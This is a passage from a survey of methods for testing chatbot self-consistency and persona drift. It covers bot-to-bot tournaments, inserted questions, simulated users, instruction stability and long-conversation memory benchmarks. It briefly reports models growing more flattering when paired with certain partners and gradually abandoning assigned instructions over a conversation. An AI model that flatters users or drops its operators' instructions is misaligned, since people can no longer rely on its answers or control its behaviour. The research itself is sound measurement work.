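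ChatMatch looks for a question that happens to come up twice in a conversation and compares the two answers, rather than inserting questions of its own. If the answers share too few words, with rare words counting for more, the program records an inconsistency. This test is crude because answers can agree without sharing words. Suppose a bot is asked twice about pets and first answers "I have a dog". The program could flag the later answer "A golden retriever called Max", which is compatible but shares hardly any words with the first, and miss "I have no dog", which contradicts it but shares most of its words. The rule as printed also searches both speakers' turns, so if one bot asks the other about its job and the other returns the question, two different but valid answers could count as an inconsistency.

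For comparison, four people talked to every bot for at least 20 exchanges and ranked all seven by general impression. Yang and colleagues measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of bots in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Seven bots form 21 pairs, so each value of τ corresponds to a number of pairs.

| Opening line | Example | τ | Pairs in the same order |
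|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hi! How are you?" | 0.62 | 17 of 21 |
| Statement | "Not feeling well this morning." | 0.71 | 18 of 21 |
| Question | "What did you do last week?" | 0.81 | 19 of 21 |

Opening with a question gave the best agreement, but its advantage over a greeting comes down to only two pairs of bots and could easily be chance. Using a simple points table instead of the rating system to turn wins into a ranking made just as large a difference. Agreement among the four people was only 0.63, which suggests that any two of them typically disagreed about four pairs.

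These figures are also about overall quality. Agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.71, a change of one pair, when Yang and colleagues left consistency out of the scoring, and to 0.24 when they left out repetition. ChatMatch is therefore mainly evidence that bot-to-bot conversations can reproduce people's general preferences.

An opening line may also stop mattering quite soon. Yang and colleagues noticed that two bots left to themselves tend to steer towards "comfort zones", such as basic personal information, whatever the first message was about.

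Conversation length had a clearer effect. The researchers tested conversations of 5 to 200 exchanges, and agreement with people was best at 100 or more. For consistency, this is because the program can compare answers only when a question recurs, which may never happen in a short conversation. AIH could work with 15 exchanges because it supplied the questions itself.

Yang and colleagues report that ChatMatch ranks the seven bots in 2 minutes 57 seconds. A person needed about 90 minutes to talk to all seven and rank them, or about 60 minutes with the Spot The Bot method. ChatMatch's time looks too short to include the conversations, so it may cover only the scoring. Forty-two conversations of 200 utterances come to 8,400 utterances, and the one graphics card that the paper lists would have had to produce 47 of them a second. Even at one utterance a second, though, the tournament would take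 under two and a half hours, and nobody would have to watch it.

### People, other bots and copies as partners

Yang and colleagues also ran their scoring program on the conversations with people and on self-chats. The last column of the table shows their counts converted to a common length.

| Partner | Inconsistencies per conversation | Exchanges | Inconsistencies per 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
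| A person | 4.59 | 21 | 21.9 |
| A different bot | 7.10 | 100 | 7.1 |
| A copy of the same bot | 0.14 | 100 | 0.14 |

A conversation between two different bots contained the most inconsistencies, but only because it was almost five times as long as one with a person. Per exchange, a conversation with a person contained three times as many. The true gap may be wider, since the counts include both speakers, and a bot-to-bot conversation has two bots that can make mistakes.

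However, the people weren't chatting normally. They had to rate each bot's consistency, which gave them a good reason to ask something twice. Yang and colleagues also observed that they kept changing the subject with new questions to finish sooner. In Li and colleagues' student conversations, annotators found about 3 contradictions per 100 exchanges. Much of the 21.9 figure probably comes from deliberate testing and the crude comparison of words.

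Two different bots need about 65 exchanges to produce as many inconsistencies as a person gets in 21, but they can hold long conversations without taking up anyone's time. One person would have collected about 32 inconsistencies from the seven bots in 90 minutes, while the tournament collected about 298.

Self-chat produced almost no inconsistencies, with an average of 0.14 per conversation, or about one in every seven conversations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of a bot and its copy to talk about the same things. A repetitive self-chat may also repeat both questions and answers, and identical answers count as consistent. Self-chats made every bot look nearly perfect on this measure of consistency, although in 2019 they had exaggerated some bots' general faults.

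Inserted questions remove part of this problem, but the partner still influences what the evaluated bot claims in the first place.

### Persona drift depends on the topic

Studies of newer language models have looked at how the subject of a conversation affects persona drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside the network. They had three models answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and then as the ordinary assistant. Each time, they recorded the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it writes. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the assistant gives a direction v, which they call the Assistant Axis. For a later reply with activations h, the position on the axis is:

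position = h · v

A high value means the network's internal state resembles its state when it acts as the assistant, while a low value means the network is closer to playing some other character.

The researchers then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They gave each simulated user a short life story and a topic, and ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users, so it didn't depend on which model played the user.

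Drift of this kind need not build up gradually. Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's position from the meaning of the user's latest message, using about 15,000 messages for each model. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies tended to be assistant-like when users asked for a checklist or a technical explanation. They tended to drift when users described their emotional troubles, pressed the model to say what its existence felt like, or asked for writing in a particular voice. A partner bot that often writes messages like these would therefore produce a lot of drift, while one that keeps asking for practical help would produce little.

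The result for coding depends on how researchers measure drift. Ding and colleagues asked 23 models personal questions about themselves as programmers and scored how assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. Seventeen models scored at least 0.3 points lower after a long real programming session than after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drop often appeared at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Lu and colleagues looked at replies to the simulated users' own messages, which were mostly about code in the coding conversations. A model could well answer those messages like an assistant and still respond out of character to a sudden question about its tastes.

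Persona drift is a change in a chatbot's manner from its default, while a contradiction is a conflict between statements it makes in the same session. For example, a chatbot asked for its favourite programming language may answer "I don't have preferences" in a fresh chat, but "Python" at the end of a long session. This is drift, and it is also a contradiction only if the chatbot said earlier in the long session that it had no preferences. A chatbot can also contradict itself without any change of character, for example by saying that a program needs 8 gigabytes of memory and, twenty turns later, that it needs 16.

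Drift research can still suggest which conversations to check for contradictions. If a bot says in one reply that it is software without feelings and in another describes its loneliness, it has probably both drifted and contradicted itself. Such pairs of replies seem most likely in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but a test with inserted questions would have to establish whether contradictions are more frequent there.

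### Conversations that settle into a pattern

When both speakers are language models, each also influences the other. The debates in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* lasted 20 turns and covered 20 controversial topics, with one model arguing for a proposal and the other against. The researchers converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When models talked to copies of themselves, the replies of different models started out close together and then separated. By the last turn, each model's replies formed their own cluster, and the distance to the nearest other cluster was greater than the typical spread within it. The same happened when the speakers had no sides to defend.

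Pairing different models moved these endpoints. Let a be where model A ends up when it talks to itself, b where model B does, and m where A ends up when it talks to B. The pull on A is:

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

An α of 0 means that A ended no closer to its partner's usual region than in self-chat, and an α of 1 means that it moved the whole way in that direction. Averaged over partners, α was 0.266 for Claude Haiku and 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. Part of each value is chance, because two self-chats by the same model also end in slightly different places, so comparing models is more informative than the values themselves. Claude Haiku moved least and pulled each of its partners more than they pulled it. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini ended 68% closer together than their self-chats had, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended no closer.

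Some of the habits that spread are easy to recognise. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Models talking to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

Changes of opinion matter more for a consistency test. After every turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle whichever side they had been given, while Grok kept to its position. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. If a test asks such a bot late in the debate whether it supports the proposal, answering "yes" contradicts its opening speech unless it acknowledges the change. A persuasive partner makes this contradiction more likely, which lowers the evaluated bot's score.

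A conversation can also reach a point where there is nothing left to test. In a May 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described connecting two copies with instructions as open as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and mutual gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages, and one transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

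A program like AIH's would find hardly any names or numbers to ask about in such messages, so extending the conversation would not add questions. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before it reached this stage. A definite task helped, but in automated safety tests where Claude had a job or role, about 13% of conversations still reached this stage within 50 turns.

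### What this means for the design of a test

A developer who uses a single partner can't tell how much of the result is due to that partner. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was the customer-service agent throughout, and only the language model playing the customer changed. The agent completed 67.0% of 115 shopping tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

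More conversations with the same partner would not remove this uncertainty. If a test uses P partners and holds n conversations with each, the variance of the average result is roughly:

variance = σₚ² / P + σ꜀² / (P × n)

Here σₚ is the spread between partners and σ꜀ is the spread between conversations with the same partner. Raising n shrinks only the second term. The four success rates above have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, part of which is chance. If the developer uses one partner, an error of about that size remains no matter how many conversations they run. With four partners, it falls to about 2 points. These figures are for completed tasks, and the spread in contradiction rates may be larger or smaller.

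AIH gives every evaluated bot the same partners, so a partner that is equally hard for all of them doesn't affect the ranking. But the debates suggest that a partner may affect one bot much more than another. It therefore makes sense to include some partners that impose their own style and others that adapt, and to publish the rate for each. A copy of the evaluated bot can be one of the partners but should not be the only one.

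Each topic needs separate results, as each kind of question does, because the overall rate depends on the mix. If a bot contradicted itself on 2% of questions in conversations about coding and 10% in conversations about personal problems (invented figures), its overall rate would be 3.6% with a partner that spent 80% of its time on coding and 8.4% with one that spent 80% on personal problems.

Every bot should also get the same opening topics. Since bots drift towards familiar subjects, the partner needs instructions to stay on topic, like those Lu and colleagues gave their simulated users. It helps to record what the conversation is about when the program inserts each question. A conversation that began with a coding problem but has turned to loneliness should be grouped with conversations about loneliness. Developers should also report the number of questions asked, because a sudden drop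 can show that the speakers have stopped saying anything testable.

### Can a bot stand in for a person?

These findings don't show whether a bot talks to another bot the way a person would. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared simulated users with real ones on the same tasks.

The most favourable result comes from Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models on either a maths problem or a document. GPT-4o then played the user in similar conversations, and another model rated the assistants. When GPT-4o had simple instructions, these ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when it had a profile of a particular person, including traits such as their knowledge of the subject and usual message length. The simulations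 cost less than 3% of the roughly $10,000 spent on the human conversations.

The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulation was meant to reproduce, so somebody had to collect those first. Once that was done, Dou and colleagues could use the simulated users to test 18 models, including new ones that none of the 107 people had tried. The human standard also varied. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they rated it differently 85% of the time, and in 35% of cases only one of them reached the right answer.

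Simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent serving them, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. These simulators gave all the necessary details at once and seldom complained. Nearly half of GPT-4o's messages contained polite wording, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

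Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found much the same in about 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a character suited to the task, wrote 2,102. Most simulated users also gave more praise and revealed more about their supposed lives. How well they matched real users varied with the subject. For example, their apparent knowledge was more realistic in job applications than in general health. A difference in contradiction rates between two topics could therefore arise partly because the partner is more realistic on one of them.

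Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers can make an agent look worse or better than real people do. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. Part of that gap is expected, because a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. But on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the rate with people was only 39%, which is harder to explain by chance. The simulation was also less accurate for some groups, with an average error of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

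Better instructions have not solved the problem so far. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found. Some habits became more human, but the simulator's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training on real users' messages can work better. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied simulated users of conversational search engines. A classifier could tell simulated messages from real ones no matter how they worded the instructions. After they trained a small model on real messages from the same kind of search, the classifier could no longer tell the two apart.

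The training data probably has to match the task. UserLM was trained on a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. It was generally the most realistic of the seven simulators that Liu and colleagues tested, but many of their test conversations came from that same collection. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 62.0 for resemblance to people, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0.

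An unrealistic simulated user can still produce a sound ranking of systems. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared their simulator's ranking of 12 search systems with one based on human assessors. The rank correlation (τ) was 0.66 for one year's test collection and 0.91 for each of two others. This agreement came from the part of the simulator that judged search results, and it remained when they removed the simulated user's persona. The scores were more sensitive than the ranking to how the user was simulated. Where real users' queries found little, queries from a simulator given only instructions raised the measured quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the trained simulator, the difference was 0.014, which could be chance.

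Using a bot as the partner is easier to justify in a test with inserted questions, such as AIH, than in these studies. A simulated customer who volunteers an order number makes the agent's task easier, whereas the partner in AIH doesn't ask the questions that test consistency. An unrealistic partner can still distort the result, though it isn't clear in which direction. Blender and Plato contradicted themselves after the other speaker had said something personal, so a partner that talks a lot about its own life may provoke more contradictions than a real user would. A partner that never argues may provoke fewer, because it never pressures the evaluated bot to take something back.

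Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every subject. For a consistency test, people could hold a few dozen conversations with the bots on the same opening topics, with the program inserting its off-record questions as before. If the bots rank in the same order in both tests, the developer has some reason to trust the larger one, though not its exact rates.

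A developer whose bot is already in use may not need volunteers or a partner bot. With the users' permission, the program can add its off-record questions to copies of real conversations, much as Ding and colleagues did with donated programming sessions. This works only for the version of the bot used in those conversations, because a new version would be tested on statements that its predecessor made.

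## 2024–2026: repeating a question through the conversation to measure the effect of length

Since 2024, researchers have studied how the length of a conversation affects a bot's answers by asking it the same question at several points. Because the question stays the same, any consistent change in the answers must come from the conversation. Neither AIH nor ChatMatch measures the effect of length, because AIH asks about each statement immediately and ChatMatch ran to 100 exchanges mainly so that questions would recur by chance.

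### An instruction tested at every exchange

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether a bot keeps following an instruction. (This is a different Li from the one who led the work on AIH.) Two copies of the same model talk for eight exchanges, each with its own system prompt. One is the evaluated bot and the other is the partner bot. The test then works like this:

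1. The program saves the finished conversation and goes back to exchange i.
2. It removes the partner's message at that point and puts a fixed question in its place. The evaluated bot receives its instruction, all the earlier exchanges and this question.
3. A few lines of code score the answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the bot followed its instruction fully.
4. The program discards the answer and repeats the procedure at the other exchanges.

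If s is the instruction, a₁, a₂ … are the partner's messages, b₁, b₂ … are the evaluated bot's replies and q is the fixed question, the score at exchange i is:

score(i) = f(answer to [s, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, q])

In one example, the evaluated bot has the instruction "Always reply in French", and its partner has an instruction to be very happy and respond with lots of joy. The partner opens with "What's your take on celebrity culture?" The fixed question is "What do you do in London as a tourist?"

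At the first exchange, the bot's input contains only its instruction and the London question. At the fifth, four exchanges that began with celebrities come between the two. A free language-detection program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. An invented answer such as "Je visite le British Museum" would score close to 1, and the same answer in English would score 0.

The questions are off-record, as in AIH, but they replace one of the partner's messages instead of coming between two ordinary ones. The scoring needs no judge, so the test takes no human time once somebody has written the instructions and the code. But it works only for properties that simple code can check. Code can detect French, for example, but it can't easily tell whether "I've always been more of a cat person" contradicts an earlier remark about dogs.

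Li, Liu and colleagues wrote 100 instructions of five kinds, covering the language of the reply, its format, multiple-choice answers, a character to play and facts to remember. Each came with its own scoring code. Some of the questions are neutral, like the one about London, while others push the bot to break its instruction. The joyful bot, for instance, has to describe its most disappointing experience. The scores therefore depend partly on how hard the questions are, so the change from one exchange to the next is more informative than the level.

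The researchers averaged the scores over 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, pairing the instructions at random. The evaluated bot gradually stopped following its instruction, and the decline was substantial within eight exchanges. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%.

The bot also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen and apparently picked up from its partner's behaviour. The researchers asked the evaluated bot the partner's question and scored the answer with the partner's code. In the example, they would ask the French-speaking bot about its worst disappointment and measure how joyful the answer was. These scores rose as the conversation went on.

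### Why the bot stopped following its instruction

Copying the partner could explain some of the decline. To check, Li, Liu and colleagues removed the partner's instruction and concluded that the instruction did not cause the drift. However, a bot can still copy a partner that has no instruction. For example, the partner will probably write in English, which a bot that should be speaking French could imitate.

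Mistakes by the evaluated bot may also build up, because its ordinary replies stay in the context, unlike the fixed questions. If it slips into English in the third exchange, that reply is in the context for every later test. Comparing conversations with and without an early slip would give some idea of how much this affects later answers, though a bot that slips early may also have had a harder instruction.

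The researchers' own explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the instruction is:

π = sum of the weights on the instruction's tokens

In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the tested model, the instruction's share of attention (π) stayed almost level while the bot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the next one. If the model spread its attention evenly, π would decline smoothly as the context grew, from 10% for a 6-token instruction in a 60-token context to 1% in a 600-token context. This pattern suggests that the partner's messages draw attention away from the instruction more than the bot's own words do.

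Li, Liu and colleagues describe this only as a "co-occurrence" of falling attention and falling obedience. They illustrate it in 12 conversations with a single attention head, one of the many attention calculations a model runs in parallel. The model they used for this illustration is a tenth the size of the one whose obedience they measured.

They also tried increasing the instruction's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. If the instruction had 4% of the attention, k = 0.5 would raise its share to 20%. This made the bot more obedient but somewhat lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Extra attention to an instruction would probably improve obedience whatever had caused the decline, so the result doesn't show what the cause was. Repeating the instruction during the conversation worked better in the later exchanges.

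Models have improved greatly since then, but they still lose assigned characters. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about their school day. After every four turns, four language models rated the latest part of the conversation on a symptom scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full character description three times raised the final average to 13.2. The best method, in which another model pointed out missing or exaggerated symptoms, raised it to 18.9.

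Some of this decline could come from the subject matter, since a student may have less to say about inattention later in the conversation. But the drop is large, and the repeated reminders would be unlikely to have helped so much if the topic were the only cause.

Leins and colleagues cite earlier work, partly by members of the same team, in which models still answered direct questions in character after their unprompted behaviour had drifted. A bot could therefore answer every inserted question about its character correctly while no longer playing that character convincingly.

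### Obedience, recall and agreement with oneself

A long conversation can make a bot disobey an instruction, forget a fact or contradict itself. One question asked late in the conversation can test for all three of these separate failures.

Suppose a developer tells a bot to reply in French. Early in the conversation, the user says they are going to Lisbon next year, and the bot says it would love to visit New York. Forty turns later, the program asks, "Where would each of us like to go next year?" The answers below are invented, and the French ones are translated.

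| Answer | Follows the instruction | Recalls the user's plan | Agrees with its own statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In French: "You, Lisbon. Me, New York." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In English: "You, Lisbon. Me, New York." | No | Yes | Yes |
| In French: "You, Madrid. Me, New York." | Yes | No | Yes |
| In French: "You, Lisbon. Me, nowhere, I hate travelling." | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last answer is a contradiction as defined at the start. A test that gave each answer a single mark would treat the last three as equally bad, although a developer would probably have to fix each one differently.

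The models that Zhu and Yuan tested could usually state the rule they had just broken. Similarly, a bot might recall its own earlier claim and still contradict it. If the program asks, "Where did you say you wanted to go?", the bot may correctly answer "New York" even if it would now claim to hate travelling. The program has to ask "Where do you want to go?" to test whether the bot's claims agree, because the first question only tests recall of the transcript.

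The studies of length mostly measure obedience, recall or persona drift. They say less about self-contradiction.

### Comparing a bot with its earlier self

Personas are harder to score than French, because no short piece of code can tell whether someone still sounds like an anxious young teacher. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between a client and an adviser, got around this by recording what the client said before the conversation. A model playing the client answers questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation. The program repeats these questions during the conversation and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If E₀ is the embedding of the first answer and Eₜ that of the answer at turn t, then:

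drift = 1 − cos(E₀, Eₜ)

Here cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Drift is 0 for identical answers and grows as the answers differ more in meaning.

Comparing embeddings works for any question, but it detects contradictions poorly. "I'm worried about money" and "I'm not worried about money" may have similar embeddings because they share a subject and nearly all their words. A client who describes the same worry in more detail will appear to have drifted. The bot also gives its first answer before the conversation, so disagreeing with that answer doesn't contradict anything the bot told its partner.

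Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two ways of presenting the conversation to the models. In the usual method, the program supplies the history with standard role labels such as "user" and "assistant". In the other, the program records who said what and, before each reply, labels every message as either the bot's own or its partner's. They tested three models, each talking to itself, on 50 personas, with three conversations per persona and up to 20 utterances per conversation.

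The second method reduced drift in eight of the nine comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.042. It had a much larger effect on echoing, where a bot takes over its partner's role. People found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the usual labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels.

Some of the damage that researchers attribute to long conversations may therefore come from the program that runs them. When two bots talk, each one's "assistant" messages are the other's "user" messages, so the roles are easy to mix up. Anyone measuring the effect of length should check for this first, and then check the judge, because the language model that looked for echoing still reported it in 3% to 24% of the conversations with the new labels.

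*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used psychological questionnaires instead. Two copies of a model discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, taken from a study of how strangers become close. After themes 12, 24 and 36, the researchers gave the model 14 questionnaires with 40 scales in total, covering personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. They tested nine models without an assigned persona, in 20 conversations each, and counted the scales on which the answers did not change significantly.

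Larger models generally changed more. The smallest version of LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) was stable on 23 of the 40 scales, but the largest (405 billion) was stable on only 7. The number of stable scales also fell from the smaller to the larger version of Qwen2 (20 to 16) and Mixtral (27 to 19). GPT-4o was stable on only 5.

Choi and colleagues read the conversations and suggest a reason. The small models often replied that they were only AIs, or explained a theme in general terms. The large ones invented memories and feelings, which then became part of the context and influenced later answers.

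This drift can occur without contradiction. If a bot invents a lonely childhood at theme 23 and later describes itself as anxious, its questionnaire score changes, but its new answer is consistent with what it said earlier.

Assigning a persona did not reliably improve stability. The largest LLaMA model became stable on 16 scales with outgoing, goal-driven personas and on 10 with emotionally sensitive ones, but GPT-4o became stable on only 2 and 6, respectively. Choi and colleagues took no measurements before theme 12, so they would have missed any change that happened early and then levelled off.

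### Personal questions during long programming sessions

Ding and colleagues found that pattern in their long programming session. They asked their full set of 25 questions on five subjects at each of the 12 positions in the session, after telling the model to set the coding task aside for a moment.

The filler text that they used for comparison had the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the session. On their scale from 0 to 3, where 3 is fully assistant-like, the drift gap is:

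drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The table gives the average gap for six models that drifted.

| Kind of question | Example | Number of questions | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Are you a person?" | 4 | 0.09 |
| Experience | "What did you do yesterday?" | 8 | 0.40 |
| Preference | "What's your favorite book?" | 4 | 0.42 |
| Itself as a programmer | "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" | 5 | 0.61 |
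| Relational | "Are we friends?" | 4 | 0.63 |

The result depends largely on which question is asked. A developer who asked only "Who are you?" would conclude that a long session had almost no effect, while one who asked about friendship would find a clear change. Models probably learn a fixed answer to "Who are you?" during training, whereas a question about friendship has no single correct answer, so the conversation can influence the reply more.

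Ding and colleagues then extended the study to 57 sessions from 29 donors. The average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points. Judges from five model families disagreed on whether it was positive or negative, but agreed that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. As with AIH, the ranking was more reliable than the scores. Among newer models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Fable 5.1 was in between.

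Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones caused about as much drift as the original, so the bot was not reacting to one particular history. Text without real content had no such effect. The presence of real programming work therefore mattered more than the amount of text.

Shortening the history didn't help much either. Programming assistants periodically replace older parts of a session with a summary to save space, and across 169 of these replacements the gap changed by an average of only −0.03. A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without personal preferences, together with an example of the expected output format, brought most models back to nearly full scores.

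These results don't show that increasingly long contexts are harmless. The models usually received only about 30,000 characters of the session, so a question asked later did not necessarily follow more text. Ding and colleagues did find the same pattern when they repeated part of the study without cutting the text. In the study of 23 models, every model read a session in which Claude had written the assistant's side, so for most of them the test could not show whether they would stand by their own words.

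### Recall over many sessions

Memory tests cover much longer relationships between speakers. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which also uses two language-model agents, but to produce the conversation history. Each agent gets a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, and the two then talk in up to 32 sessions. They can share pictures and look up what they said earlier. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens.

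People then edit the conversations to keep them consistent over time and faithful to the timelines. A model that took no part in the conversations answers questions about them. LoCoMo therefore tests recall. It can't show whether a speaker would contradict itself, because the editors have already corrected inconsistencies.

The released version has only ten conversations, with 1,986 questions. *AMA* (2026) gives the numbers for the four most commonly used types: 841 questions need one piece of information, 282 need several, 321 concern dates or the order of events, and 96 also require general knowledge. The remaining questions have no answer in the conversation. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), a study of compressed histories, leaves these out because a system gets full marks for replying that no information is available, even if it has lost the entire conversation.

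The original scores are based on word overlap. If P is the share of words in the reply that match the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the reply contains, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the correct answer is "New York" and the model replies, "You said you'd love to visit New York next year." Two of the reply's ten words match, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33, even though the reply is correct. Most newer studies instead have a language model judge whether an answer is correct.

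*Beyond Recall* (2026) lists the main results. In 2024, people scored 87.9, GPT-4-turbo scored 32.1 and the best system, which searched the conversation for relevant passages, scored 41.4. The latest version of Mem0, a commercial memory system, has since reached 91.6. This is higher than the human score, but the two are not comparable if one measures word overlap and the other comes from a judge.

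Errors in the answer key also limit what can be learned from such scores. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports errors in 99 of 1,540 official answers (6.4%). A strict judge would therefore give a system with perfect recall about 93.6, so a system at 91.6 has hardly any room to improve. But the usual judge isn't strict, and it accepted up to 63% of answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong.

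Studies that supposedly use the same test can also report very different numbers. In *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), a judge gave a model that received the whole conversation a score of only 33.4. In *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026), GPT-4o scored 29.5 with the full conversation, but that score measured word overlap. Recent studies also tend to use small or older models to answer the questions. *ContextFact* (November 2026), for example, uses GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. A low LoCoMo score from 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the best current models.

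LoCoMo's 16,000-token conversations are no longer much of a challenge. The best current systems answer nearly every question about a fact from a single session in LongMemEval-S, whose histories are about seven times as long. Penfield Labs objects that even these histories fit into a modern model's context, so the test doesn't require a separate memory. This is less of a problem for measuring consistency within one conversation, since a chatbot normally has the conversation in its context.

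Newer tests are designed to make recall harder without relying only on length. In LoCoMo-Plus, which *T-Mem* (2026) uses, the questions share no obvious wording with the relevant part of the conversation. In an invented example, a user says in March that coffee keeps them awake, and in June asks whether to buy an espresso machine. A system that searches for matching words may miss the connection. The same idea could make consistency tests harder, because a bot that repeats "I have no dog" when asked directly might still mention walking its dog when asked about its morning.

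### How to isolate the effect of length

None of these studies measures how a bot's contradiction rate changes with the distance between a statement and the question about it. Their methods could measure this with some changes.

The statement being tested has to be the bot's own, so the partner bot can ask, "Where would you like to travel next year?" at a chosen turn, and the bot's answer stays in the conversation. The program later asks the same question without adding this exchange to the conversation, and compares the answers. Repeating the question a few times immediately after the first answer shows how often the bot contradicts itself even with no conversation in between.

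Next, the program has to vary distance and total length separately. In the test by Li, Liu and colleagues, the instruction is always at the beginning, so each exchange increases both. Moving the statement separates them:

| Statement at turn | Question at turn | Distance | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 42 | 52 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 52 | 50 | 52 |

The first two rows have the same distance but different total lengths. The third row has the same total length as the second but a greater distance, so if the bot contradicts itself more often in the third, the distance is a likely reason.

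It isn't the only possible one, because the statement's position has changed too. Position and distance always add up to the total length:

position of the statement + distance = position of the question

A developer therefore can't change just one of the three. This matters because some models favour text at the beginning, as BART did in the experiments by Lotfi and colleagues. The developer can reduce the problem by starting every conversation with small talk, so that no statement comes first, and by testing many positions instead of three.

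The text between the statement and the question also needs a control. One version of the conversation can continue normally, a second can switch to an unrelated real conversation, and a third to meaningless filler, all of the same length. Suppose a bot contradicts itself on 3% of questions asked immediately, 5% after 50 turns of filler and 9% after 50 turns of normal conversation (invented figures). Length alone would then account for about 2 percentage points and the content of the conversation for another 4. The unrelated conversation would show whether any realistic talk has this effect or only talk connected with the original claim. Testing with filler alone could understate the effect of a long conversation, since nonsense may distract a model less than a partner's talk about their own holiday plans.

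To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as a rise from 3% to 5%, a developer needs about 1,500 independent questions for each version. The developer may need fewer if every version uses the same statements, or more if one conversation includes several questions, because those answers may be related.

The program should also check whether the bot has repeated its claim since first making it. If the bot makes a claim about New York at turn 2 and mentions it again at turn 45, a question at turn 52 tests a distance of only 7 turns from the latest mention. The program should count these cases separately rather than drop them, because the remaining claims would mostly be ones the bot seldom repeats, and those may be the ones it is most likely to contradict.

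The contradiction rate should be measured on the same set of conversations at every distance. If half of them end before turn 52, the later results come only from the rest, which may have been more coherent. The rate could then appear to fall with length because the worst conversations had already ended.

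## 2025–2026: chained questioning and comparison with people

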